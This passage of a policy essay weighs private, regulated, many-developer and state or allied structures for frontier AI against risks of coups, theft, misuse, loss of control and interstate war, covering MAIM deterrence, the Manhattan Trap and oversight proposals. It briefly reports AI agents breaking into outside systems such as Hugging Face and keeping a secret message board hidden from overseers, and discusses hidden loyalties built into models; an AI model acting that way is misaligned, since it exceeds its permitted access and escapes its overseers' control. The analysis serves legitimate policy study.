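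Competition also restrains the companies. A chief executive who planned to take power would face several rivals with similar models and strong reasons to stop him. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, which seems too short a lead for a coup. But a few months could be worth much more if AI speeds up research. Davidson and his co-authors fear that situation most, and it is also where competition is least reliable as a restraint.

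The strongest objection is that governments are the greater danger. Leaders who seize power unlawfully usually come from the army or already hold office, and they start with soldiers and a claim to be obeyed. AI that obeyed every order would help them more than it would help a businessman. A company can also protect citizens from their own government by refusing to help with mass surveillance. Davidson and his co-authors would accept much of this, since their argument covers heads of state too.

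### What more owners, or a public owner, would change

Concentration causes this danger more directly than it causes theft, misuse or loss of control. If ten independent developers had models of about the same quality, none of their leaders could have exclusive access to a decisive capability. An army could buy from several developers, so a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would affect only part of its forces. The army could also use one company's models to inspect another's. The developers would have to be independent in practice, because a loyalty hidden in a shared open-weight model could spread to every product built on it. Having ten developers would also make misuse harder to prevent.

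State ownership would take the strongest models away from chief executives and put them under a president or prime minister who already commands the armed forces. This would make a private coup less likely, but it could make a coup by the head of government easier unless the project's safeguards bound that person too. An engineer inside the project could still try to build a hidden loyalty into a model, and official secrecy might make it harder for the courts, legislators or the press to discover it.

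## Does the companies' race make conflict between states more likely?

A company planning a coup would need a lead that nobody could close in time. Some strategists expect superintelligence to give a country that kind of lead over its rivals. A government that believes this may see a foreign company's progress as a sign that it will be defeated, and may consider attacking while it still can.

### What a decisive advantage would require

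Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this belief in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq but a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks in a 100-hour ground war, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

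Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, working as billions of automated scientists and engineers, to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same gap as in the Gulf War, while a lead of six months equals only five years. He also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, but this depends on AI jumping suddenly from roughly human level to something far better, which might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon.

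Several things would have to be true at once:

1. AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader pulls away.
2. Rivals cannot copy or steal the work in the meantime.
3. The leader turns its discoveries into working forces before rivals can respond.
4. Those forces can overcome nuclear weapons.

The second condition looks doubtful. Chinese open-weight models trail the best American models by months, and Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories. The third condition is hard to meet quickly because, even with a brilliant design, a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The fourth matters most because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

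### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Aschenbrenner thinks advanced AI could probably defeat a rival state's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that an attacker could count on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time, and could never rehearse the whole operation. If a country has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying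 them all is only about 5%, and on average three survive. Even at 99.9% per weapon, the attacker fails to destroy them all about one time in four.

The defender can also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding weapons near the enemy's ports in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. Fearon's best example is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny beside America's or China's. If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

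Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to work, which would push states into costly and perhaps dangerous countermeasures and make each side more afraid of the other in a crisis. It could also help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He cannot rule out more extreme powers, and he has no answer if AI could, for example, brainwash an enemy's generals, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not then be among the five biggest problems.

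Fearon has the stronger argument, because the attack in Aschenbrenner's scenario would have to be nearly perfect. The defender could retaliate with only a few surviving warheads. But a war could start even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on leaders' beliefs and expectations about the technology. If they wrongly think a rival is about to win permanently, they may strike.

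### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), builds a theory of deterrence on that fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it, because a rival that keeps control can dominate everyone else, and an AI that nobody controls endangers everyone. They conclude that a state will sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and that a rival that expects this will not start one.

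They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the leading powers. Sabotage would start quietly, with spying and then with insiders or hackers who spoil a training run. If that failed, a state might openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and missiles would be a last resort.

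Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to take several steps to keep this arrangement stable:

- States make the steps of escalation clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- They develop cyber weapons that can stop an AI project without missiles.
- Developers build large data centres far from cities.
- Governments allow enough transparency, for instance through inspections, for a rival to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary use of AI.

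*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM would also require developers to be secure enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but insecure enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. On RAND's scale of security levels, they would need at least SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs, but less than SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. But a foreign agency that can get in to damage a model can probably copy it too, so a government that takes theft seriously will want to close the gaps that MAIM relies on.

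### Would the threat work?

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks MAIM's basic threat is not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The small number of frontier developers weakens this objection a little, since a saboteur might concentrate on one or two of them. But a developer that lost a data centre could rent another, because the leading developers use only part of the world's AI chips.

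History also gives some reason for doubt. States have long used sabotage, assassination and air strikes to stop others from developing nuclear weapons. But when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States would each be attacking a country that could destroy its cities.

Sabotage might still be useful if it only delayed AI progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence would probably slow progress rather than stop it for good, but that mutual slowing is the opposite of a race. It also warns that companies might become very good at resisting covert sabotage. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, and carrying out that threat would mean starting a war, whereas covert sabotage had been safe.

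The comparison with the Cold War also has problems. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, so each side knows what it must not do. Mazarr adds that the Cold War was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would have to be permanently ready to strike first, on evidence that may be ambiguous. Mazarr and two colleagues feared that this would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

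### Can a rival see how close a company is?

Deterrence by sabotage depends on timing. A state that attacks too early risks war over nothing, but if it waits too long, the other side may already be able to stop the attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, agrees with them that states will not remain passive, but its *Refining MAIM* finds their proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

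How easily other states can see progress toward superintelligence depends largely on what building it would require. If it takes a huge new training run, foreign agencies can look for the power plants and data centres, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that they might sabotage the run relatively easily. If a developer needs only modest further training of a model it already has, outsiders may see little. Satellite images of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are being used to improve a model or to serve customers.

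The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* criticises the common assumption that great powers will know how far their competitors have got and recognise the critical threshold before anyone reaches it. But governments do sometimes track their rivals' progress. Jake Sullivan's staff, for example, were following DeepSeek well before its model surprised the public. Espionage also reveals more than satellite images do. If China has penetrated American laboratories as deeply as Jeremie and Edouard Harris claim, the bigger problem may be how little Washington knows about Chinese progress.

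Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think states would probably threaten sabotage even if no strategist recommended it, and that governments can make that impulse less dangerous with stabilising measures. This is a good answer to someone who thinks states would otherwise leave each other's projects alone, but a weaker one to Arnold, because a strong impulse to attack is most dangerous when states have poor information.

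Deterrence can still work without a clear threshold. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely come close to an explicit red line, whereas a vaguer threat may keep the opponent further away. But if the threat is vague, the two sides may disagree about when one of them has gone too far.

### How uncertainty can lead to an attack

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why information matters so much. A state prefers sabotage when it expects to lose more by waiting than from the sabotage itself and any escalation that follows.

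Suppose that a state would lose 100 units if a rival gained a decisive advantage. Sabotaging the rival would lose it 2 units and carry a 10% chance of starting a war that would lose it another 150. The expected loss from sabotage is therefore 17 units, including 15 from the risk of war. A company in the rival country then announces that it is close to superintelligence. The chance that it will soon succeed is 2% if it is boasting and 40% if it is sincere.

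| What the state knows | Chance of success | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of sabotage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is boasting | 2% | 2 | 17 | wait |
| The company is sincere | 40% | 40 | 17 | sabotage |
| Either is equally likely | 21% | 21 | 17 | sabotage |

A state that cannot tell a boast from a sincere claim attacks in both cases. If it could inspect the company, it would attack only when the claim was sincere, which would prevent half of the attacks. Uncertainty can also lead a state to wait. If it thinks three out of four such claims are boasts, its expected loss from waiting falls to 11.5 and it does not attack, even though the company may be about to succeed.

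The result also depends on the other numbers. The table assumes that sabotage always works. If it works only half the time, it prevents a loss of 10.5 in the uncertain case, which is less than the loss the state would suffer from carrying it out, so the state waits. The state also waits if leaders accept most of Fearon's argument and put the loss from coming second at 50 instead of 100. Persuading leaders that a lead in AI is less decisive can therefore prevent an attack, just as giving them better information about the company can.

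### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and conclude that racing for it would be self-defeating. They call this problem the "Manhattan Trap", after the American project that built the atomic bomb. In their AI Frontiers article *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), they describe three obstacles that a country would have to overcome in turn.

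First, a country racing to build superintelligence must avoid war. If superintelligence would let the United States subordinate China permanently, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished, perhaps with a strike small enough to avoid full nuclear retaliation. Second, the country must keep control of the system. To be decisive, the system would have to improve much faster than its competitors, which would leave little time to find out whether it is safe. A system that can defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped. Finally, the country must preserve its own democracy, because whoever controls a system stronger than all foreign armies is also stronger than Congress, the courts and the police.

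This reasoning is a problem for people who justify racing by the size of the prize, because a larger prize makes all three dangers worse. It is less of a problem for those who want a lead in AI for more ordinary reasons, such as better military logistics or a stronger economy.

Aschenbrenner shares the premise about decisive advantage and still wants the United States to race. He thinks a comfortable lead would let the country pause for, say, six months at a critical point to make its AI systems safer, and that a country only two months ahead could not risk such a pause. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so a six-month pause would use up between half and all of it. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs a longer lead than the United States seems to have, and the effort to get one might provoke China.

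The two sides also disagree about cooperation. Aschenbrenner calls a treaty on safety "fanciful", because each government would be tempted to break out of it and win. Katzke and Futerman reply that the countries are in a "trust dilemma", where, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other is holding back too. They think intelligence agencies could verify restraint by monitoring electricity use, data centres and the movements of leading researchers.

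They add that checks do not need to be perfect, because the more terrible a race would be, the more doubt each side should tolerate. This is true only if losing to a country that cheats would be about as bad as racing it. If a race would probably end with uncontrollable AI whoever won, a government has little to lose by trusting its rival. But a government would want very good evidence before it stopped racing if a rival that cheated would probably keep control of its AI and rule over everyone else. The case for mutual restraint therefore depends on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, which is one of the questions experts disagree about most.

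### RAND's case for surviving the race

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND proposed a wider way to think about AGI in 2025. In testimony to the Senate based on their paper, Mitre listed five hard problems for national security:

- A "wonder weapon" could suddenly give its first owner a decisive advantage, for example a cyberattack that also disables the victim's ability to respond.
- A broader shift could change the balance of power, in favour of whichever countries adopt AGI best.
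- People without expertise could learn to develop dangerous weapons.
- AI systems could act as independent players beyond human control.
- The race itself could make the world less stable, because states may act on mistaken beliefs about what AGI can do and what their rivals intend.

Solving one problem can make another worse. Mitre told RAND that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would make sense if keeping the lead were all that mattered, but that it might spur China to race. A moratorium would help prevent AI from escaping control but might let China get ahead. Fearon thinks the first two problems are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack, and would put more effort into the third.

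The second problem also counts against the idea that the winner takes all. According to Mitre, military history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than making the breakthrough first. Mueller suggests that China might even be content for the Americans to reach AGI first, if it expected to copy the technology and use it better. Sabotage would then hurt China by destroying research it hoped to steal.

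Frelinger and Mueller developed this scepticism into a policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026). They took the name from nuclear planning, where "rideout" meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it. By the late 1960s enough weapons could survive a first strike that leaders could take their time in a crisis.

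The strategy would make American data centres, chips and networks harder to disable and prepare the armed forces to counter new AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. In a September podcast, RAND (2026) compared the race to "shooting the rapids", where getting through alive matters more than finishing first. Mueller said the government has only limited influence over the pace of AI and cannot predict far ahead.

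Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He would add a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence about foreign progress, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would gain control over the rest in a single moment.

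These strategies conflict with MAIM in practice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to remain able to stop a dangerous project, while Frelinger and Mueller want American projects to survive an attempt to stop them. A well-protected data centre gives China less reason to strike, but it also leaves Washington freer to race. Resilience is also expensive, and Mueller concedes that partial protection may achieve little if an enemy can choose an undefended target.

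If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, resilience is the safer choice, because it reduces the damage from many kinds of attack and doesn't depend on guessing when a rival is about to win. It would help much less if Aschenbrenner were right that a lead of months would be decisive. So far, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be acting on Aschenbrenner's view. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a long contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

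### When the racers are companies

American companies decide for themselves when to train a model, what to announce and what to hide, so a foreign intelligence service has to guess how far they are acting for the US government. Theories of the race often treat each country as a single player. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China.

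Companies can raise money and hire researchers more easily if they sound close to building superintelligence. An official in Beijing may not know how much to discount their claims. The Trump administration's broad use of the term "super intelligence" makes those claims harder to judge, since a foreign reader could easily mistake its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, for a state project to build superintelligence.

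Silence can be just as misleading. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to keep it from criminals, but a Chinese official who saw large American companies receive the model could reasonably have wondered whether the United States was preparing a cyber weapon. The talks on AI that Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold could let officials ask about such concerns, but the answers would reassure them only if they believed them.

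Private ownership may also partly reassure a rival. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI developed by an American company. If so, they would have less reason to fear that the United States will use it against them. They may still fear that the company will lose control of it, and they would have some grounds for that fear after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

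A government that wants to reassure its rival also cannot promise that companies will hold back unless it has the power to make them. Susan Rice's proposed freeze assumes that both governments have this power. Without it, Washington could promise not to sabotage Chinese projects, but it could not promise that American companies would stop short of superintelligence.

Sabotage of a company is also hard to identify, because a foreign state, a resentful employee or an ordinary software bug could each damage a training run. A foreign agency may be tempted to sabotage a company because it could deny responsibility. American officials who expect sabotage might also blame China for an accident.

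Faster progress would shorten this uncertain period, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could therefore be more stable. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage responds that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Of the two changes Kreps proposes, openness seems better than speed, because it reduces the risk of misjudgement without giving companies another reason to hurry.

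Having more developers would not do much to reduce the risk of conflict if they were all American. The Chinese government would worry about an American advantage, and ten American companies at the frontier could alarm it as much as one, while leaving it with more claims to interpret. If Chinese companies kept pace, China would fear a sudden defeat less, but Americans who expect the winner to take all would find that frightening.

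A state project could take a single position and keep to a treaty more easily than several companies could. But it would also confirm a suspicious rival's fears about the companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because China would notice it and be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

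## Would more developers, or a state project, be safer?

Like a state project, other ways of organising frontier AI involve trade-offs, because a change that reduces one danger often adds to another.

Most proposals fit one of four arrangements. Under light rules, a few companies decide for themselves how to secure, test and release their models. The American position in 2026 is close to this. Under binding oversight, the same companies would have to meet legal standards, and a regulator could stop a training run or a release. In the third arrangement, many developers would build the most advanced models. In the fourth, a government would run a single project, alone or with allies.

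| | Few companies, light rules | Few companies, binding oversight | Many developers | One state or allied project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | few targets, uneven security | few targets, required security | many targets, some weak | one target, strictest security |
| Misuse | each company sets its own safeguards | minimum safeguards for all | the most careless developer sets the limit | easiest to restrict access |
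| Loss of control | companies in a race check themselves | outsiders can halt the work | more tests, less supervision of each | no domestic race, more secrecy |
| Dependence | few suppliers | few suppliers, perhaps on clearer terms | easiest to switch supplier | one supplier |
| Private power | large and hard to see | large but visible | smallest | small, but government power grows |
| Conflict between states | rivals have to guess | restraint is easier to verify | more claims to interpret, faster race | clearer signals, greater alarm |

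These entries are judgements. They assume that regulators are competent and that developers are independent of one another, and a government cannot take either for granted. On those assumptions, binding oversight is better than light rules on every danger except dependence, where it changes little. More developers would help most with dependence and private power, but would make theft and misuse worse. A state project protects secrets best, but it gives the government the same power that people fear companies having.

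### What having few companies makes possible

The case for keeping the industry concentrated is mainly practical. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that governments could cover frontier AI by watching 5–10 companies worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield's plan for domestic oversight takes advantage of this:

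1. A company notifies the government before a very large training run. If the risks grow, it also has to submit a risk assessment for approval.
2. The company meets set standards for protecting the model's weights.
3. Owners of the largest data centres report how they use their chips. Auditors could check by sending coded challenges to random chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run.
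4. Independent testers examine the model, and regulators can demand changes before its release.

If a company refused, governments would not let it accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. That penalty would be hard to enforce if dozens of suppliers sold such chips.

The inspectors would also have a manageable workload. When Belfield wrote, a frontier company did one or two such training runs a year, so ten companies would have done at most 20. Companies now introduce models more often. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 between April and September 2026, though a new version does not always need training from scratch. Fifty developers working at that pace would overwhelm almost any inspectorate.

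Large companies also help the United States stay ahead of China. Corrigan (2025) accepts this, although he argues for more competition in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The biggest companies have uniquely large amounts of data, computing power and money, and he thinks American leadership in AI would almost certainly diminish if they became less dominant. He adds that breaking them up would still leave much of their capacity in the economy, in separate companies.

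Having only a few developers makes inspection easier, but that helps only if somebody inspects them. OpenAI was one of a handful of developers that a regulator would have had to watch, yet nobody outside the company could have noticed its agents' secret message board in May 2026. Under light rules, the country gets little of the benefit of concentration while still having its drawbacks.

A few companies could also agree to slow down, but competitors that jointly limit output risk breaking antitrust law. CNAS wants the government to say when AI companies may coordinate on safety and how much concentration it will accept. Others suspect that safety is a pretext. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls a petition for an antitrust exemption on safety grounds "dubious". A narrow exemption that covered test results and pauses, but not prices or customers,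 would address much of that suspicion.

### Would more developers have different flaws?

Corrigan's main security argument against concentration is that American AI could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers produce nearly identical technology with the same vulnerabilities and blind spots. A single flaw might then affect every leading model, just as a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety of wheat.

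There is some evidence that the developers share a weakness. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into outside systems during testing or other work. However, it could also be that several companies set up similar tests badly.

Corrigan's example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a fault at one security company disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. The outage shows the danger of relying on one supplier, and a second supplier would have reduced that danger. A monoculture, in which developers all use the same methods, is harder to fix because even ten developers could all fail in the same way. Corrigan therefore wants different kinds of companies working on different kinds of AI, not just more companies.

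He also fears surprises from abroad. American carmakers suffered for decades after Japanese companies introduced smaller, more efficient cars in the 1970s, and he thinks something similar happened with DeepSeek. The leading American developers had all followed the same expensive approach, while export controls left the Chinese company short of chips and forced it to find a cheaper one. A more varied American industry might have found it first, but an American start-up that could rent all the chips it wanted would not have been under the same pressure.

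Economists have found that competition increases innovation up to a point, then reduces it because rivals copy advances quickly and thin profits leave less money for research. Corrigan counts faster innovation as a benefit to national security, but for someone worried about loss of control, it is partly a drawback. He criticises AT&T, once the American telephone monopoly, for keeping the answering machine off the market to protect its business. Anthropic also held back an invention when it withheld Mythos Preview, and doing so would have achieved little if the company had had twenty close rivals.

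More rivals would also leave each developer less time for testing, at least if the rivals brought new chips with them. Some of Corrigan's remedies avoid this problem. He wants more competition among companies that rent out computing power, fairer conditions for companies that develop models and applications, and open access to the app stores and software packages through which these developers reach customers. Many of the beneficiaries adapt existing models or sell products based on them, so a government could make the market more competitive without adding many developers at the frontier.

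### Public computing and rules for utilities

The government could also develop some AI itself while leaving the companies in private hands. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Pascal published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that the government own and run data centres, cloud services and models alongside the private ones. The government would also regulate private AI companies somewhat as it regulates electricity or telephone companies, to encourage competition and prevent abuses of power.

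Sitaraman and Pascal are answering Sam Altman, who said in July of that year that the future of AI would be either American-led or authoritarian. They think his argument implies that the country must rely on its leading companies and leave them alone. They reply that unregulated "national champions" pose considerable security risks of their own.

The most useful part of the plan for security may be its proposal that the government hire many more AI specialists. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that agencies that contract out technical work often pay high rates for uneven results and lose the ability to judge what they are buying. Government specialists could have tested the disputed flaw that led the Commerce Department to suspend two Anthropic models in June 2026.

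A public model would also give agencies a backup if a supplier withdrew. It would probably not be the best model available, since the National AI Research Resource, the existing federal scheme to give researchers access to computing, is only a small pilot. But a hospital that has lost its usual supplier can still do a lot with a year-old model.

The regulatory half of the plan is harder to apply to dangerous models. Utility law often obliges a company to serve every customer on fair terms. Unless it had exceptions, that duty would have prevented Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Sitaraman and Pascal deliberately leave out the debate over open-weight models, so their plan also does little about misuse of models that anyone can download.

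### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quotes this proposal and asks how the government could make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether it should exist.

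A single project would have one clear advantage. Companies weaken their own safety rules when they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them, whereas a project with no domestic competitors could apply one set of limits to all its work. Hastings-Woodhouse would give even junior staff the power to stop it:

1. A technical employee who suspects an imminent danger tells a designated colleague, who halts the training run at once.
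2. The employee justifies the halt to the project's audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour.
3. A longer pause needs approval from increasingly senior people, and a civilian board of technical experts has the final say.
4. Before training moves to its next stage, staff present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptable. The board must approve it by more than a simple majority.

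This procedure might have helped at OpenAI, where staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

The other features include protected channels for dissent, technology to verify international agreements, limits on how far AI may automate the project's research, and a division that tracks foreign progress and prepares for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses are likely. Pausing would be difficult for a project whose stated purpose was to win a race. The board might have the legal power to say no, but its members would be under great pressure to continue if intelligence reports suggested that China was close behind.

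The features also protect the public better against accidents than against misuse by the people in charge. The board would judge technical safety, while politicians and officials would decide how to use the AI. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from the paper, although the president would control the strongest models. Courts and legislators would therefore need to oversee the project's use of AI as well as its safety.

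A secure project would also lose staff. Belfield writes that employees at many government facilities must be citizens, have no close relatives in hostile states, and answer questions about their finances, sex lives and drug use. They may need permission to attend a conference abroad, and they work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. He expects such rules to badly affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. The rules would also exclude many of the industry's foreign researchers.

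### Who would own it?

The comparison with the atomic bomb leaves out a practical problem, which is that a state AI project may have to buy out existing companies. The government did not face this problem in 1942 because no companies were building atomic bombs. Gibbons (2026) argues more generally in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Belfield thinks full nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them for less would bring lawsuits and strong political opposition. The government might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets it require companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Act also lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. The government could direct so many chips to its own project that no one else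 could train frontier models, while leaving the companies privately owned. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice.

Some commentators want the government to take over AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says it cannot be left to oligarchs. The R Street Institute opposes government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as does Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that he opposed even partial government ownership, although the administration had taken a 10% stake in Intel. He also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives, but would rely on existing law to restrain them.

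Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic welcome state involvement because it would shift their legal liabilities and steady their finances. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that neither company's chief executive, Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, had spoken of nationalisation. Karp is not neutral, since Palantir competes for some of the same government customers. But the incentive he describes is real, and a takeover could rescue the companies if it paid shareholders well and assumed the companies' debts and lawsuits.

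### Sharing a project with allies

Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, democratic allies and the companies. Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but he thinks the military uses of frontier AI make it impossible to include rivals as CERN did. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which Lockheed Martin leads. Allies join at different levels depending on how much they pay, and their level determines how much technology they receive and how soon they get aircraft. In the AI version, the data centres would be in the United States under American guard, and the companies would still make a profit.

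Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse by those who run it. A national project comes first only on security, and a private one only on feasibility. These are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an open debate. The ranking is also less favourable to an allied project than it looks, because he puts that project last on feasibility and its other advantages depend on it being started.

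His best argument is that a joint project would give China less reason to fear a surprise attack. A Chinese leader might fear that an American president would secretly order an attack with new AI capabilities, but it would be hard to persuade several allies and companies to join such a plan without a leak. A joint project would also have to tell its members when it was training a model and give them the test results, and it could share some of that information with China.

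Allies would have limited control over the partnership. Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions, while allies could object or withdraw. Allies that supply the chip industry would have some bargaining power. A hospital in Lyon would be safer from a sudden loss of access only if France had negotiated a firm right to use the models. A country outside the alliance might be worse off than it is now.

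The project would also be slow and very expensive. Belfield projects that a frontier training run in 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, more than the world had at the end of 2025. Other buyers would order the newest chips while governments were still negotiating, so the project would have to wait for the next generation. The F-35 programme, whose initial cost Belfield puts at $400 billion, is notorious for delays and overspending. Private developers would probably stay ahead for years unless governments restricted them or brought them into the project.

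### Do open-weight models make the question temporary?

If open-weight models keep matching the leaders within months, it matters little who first trains a model with any particular capability, because neither a regulator nor a state project can recall a model that people have downloaded. Competition from free models may also weaken the leading companies. Karp thinks it is already straining their finances, though CNAS sees great uncertainty about how much of the market will settle for AI that is merely good enough.

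But the leaders keep renewing their advantage, so the question comes up again with each new capability. It would become more pressing if AI began to speed up its own development, or if developers stopped publishing their models' weights. Rising training costs give developers a reason to stop, because a company that gives away its best model has to recover the money some other way.

Open-weight models weaken the case for a state project more than the case for oversight. A government that spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a lead of a few months would be tempted to ban the publication of rival models at home, but it could not prevent their publication in China. A regulator that required companies to report incidents and protect their weights would be useful even if the lead was short.

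### Rules worth having even if the fears are wrong

In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, looked for measures that the United States would not regret if AI turned out to be less dangerous than many people fear. They work with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and were responding to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. Their main concern is AI that automates AI research. A measure has to meet five criteria:

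- It applies only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It hardly slows the spread of existing AI, and preferably speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
- It does not systematically put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

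Their transparency proposals, for example, would have Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Companies would share scientific findings about AI progress voluntarily, because some findings could help foreign competitors.

A state takeover fails at least the third criterion and probably the fifth. It would be a very expensive mistake if the fears proved wrong, and a future government could misuse it. Public data centres do better, because researchers could use them whatever happened. Belfield's requirement for approval before training is harder to judge. It would apply to very few companies, but if the fears proved wrong, it would have delayed useful models needlessly.

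The fifth criterion reflects a common objection to binding oversight. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) reports the suspicion that large companies want complex safety rules because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff, while start-ups cannot. Belfield would avoid most of this problem by applying the rules only above a threshold of training compute, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a company that can pay for that much computing can also pay for an inspection.

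If training methods keep improving at their past rate, however, in two years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with only about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and escape scrutiny. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time, which would let even more such models escape scrutiny. Regulators would therefore also need to test what models below the threshold can do.

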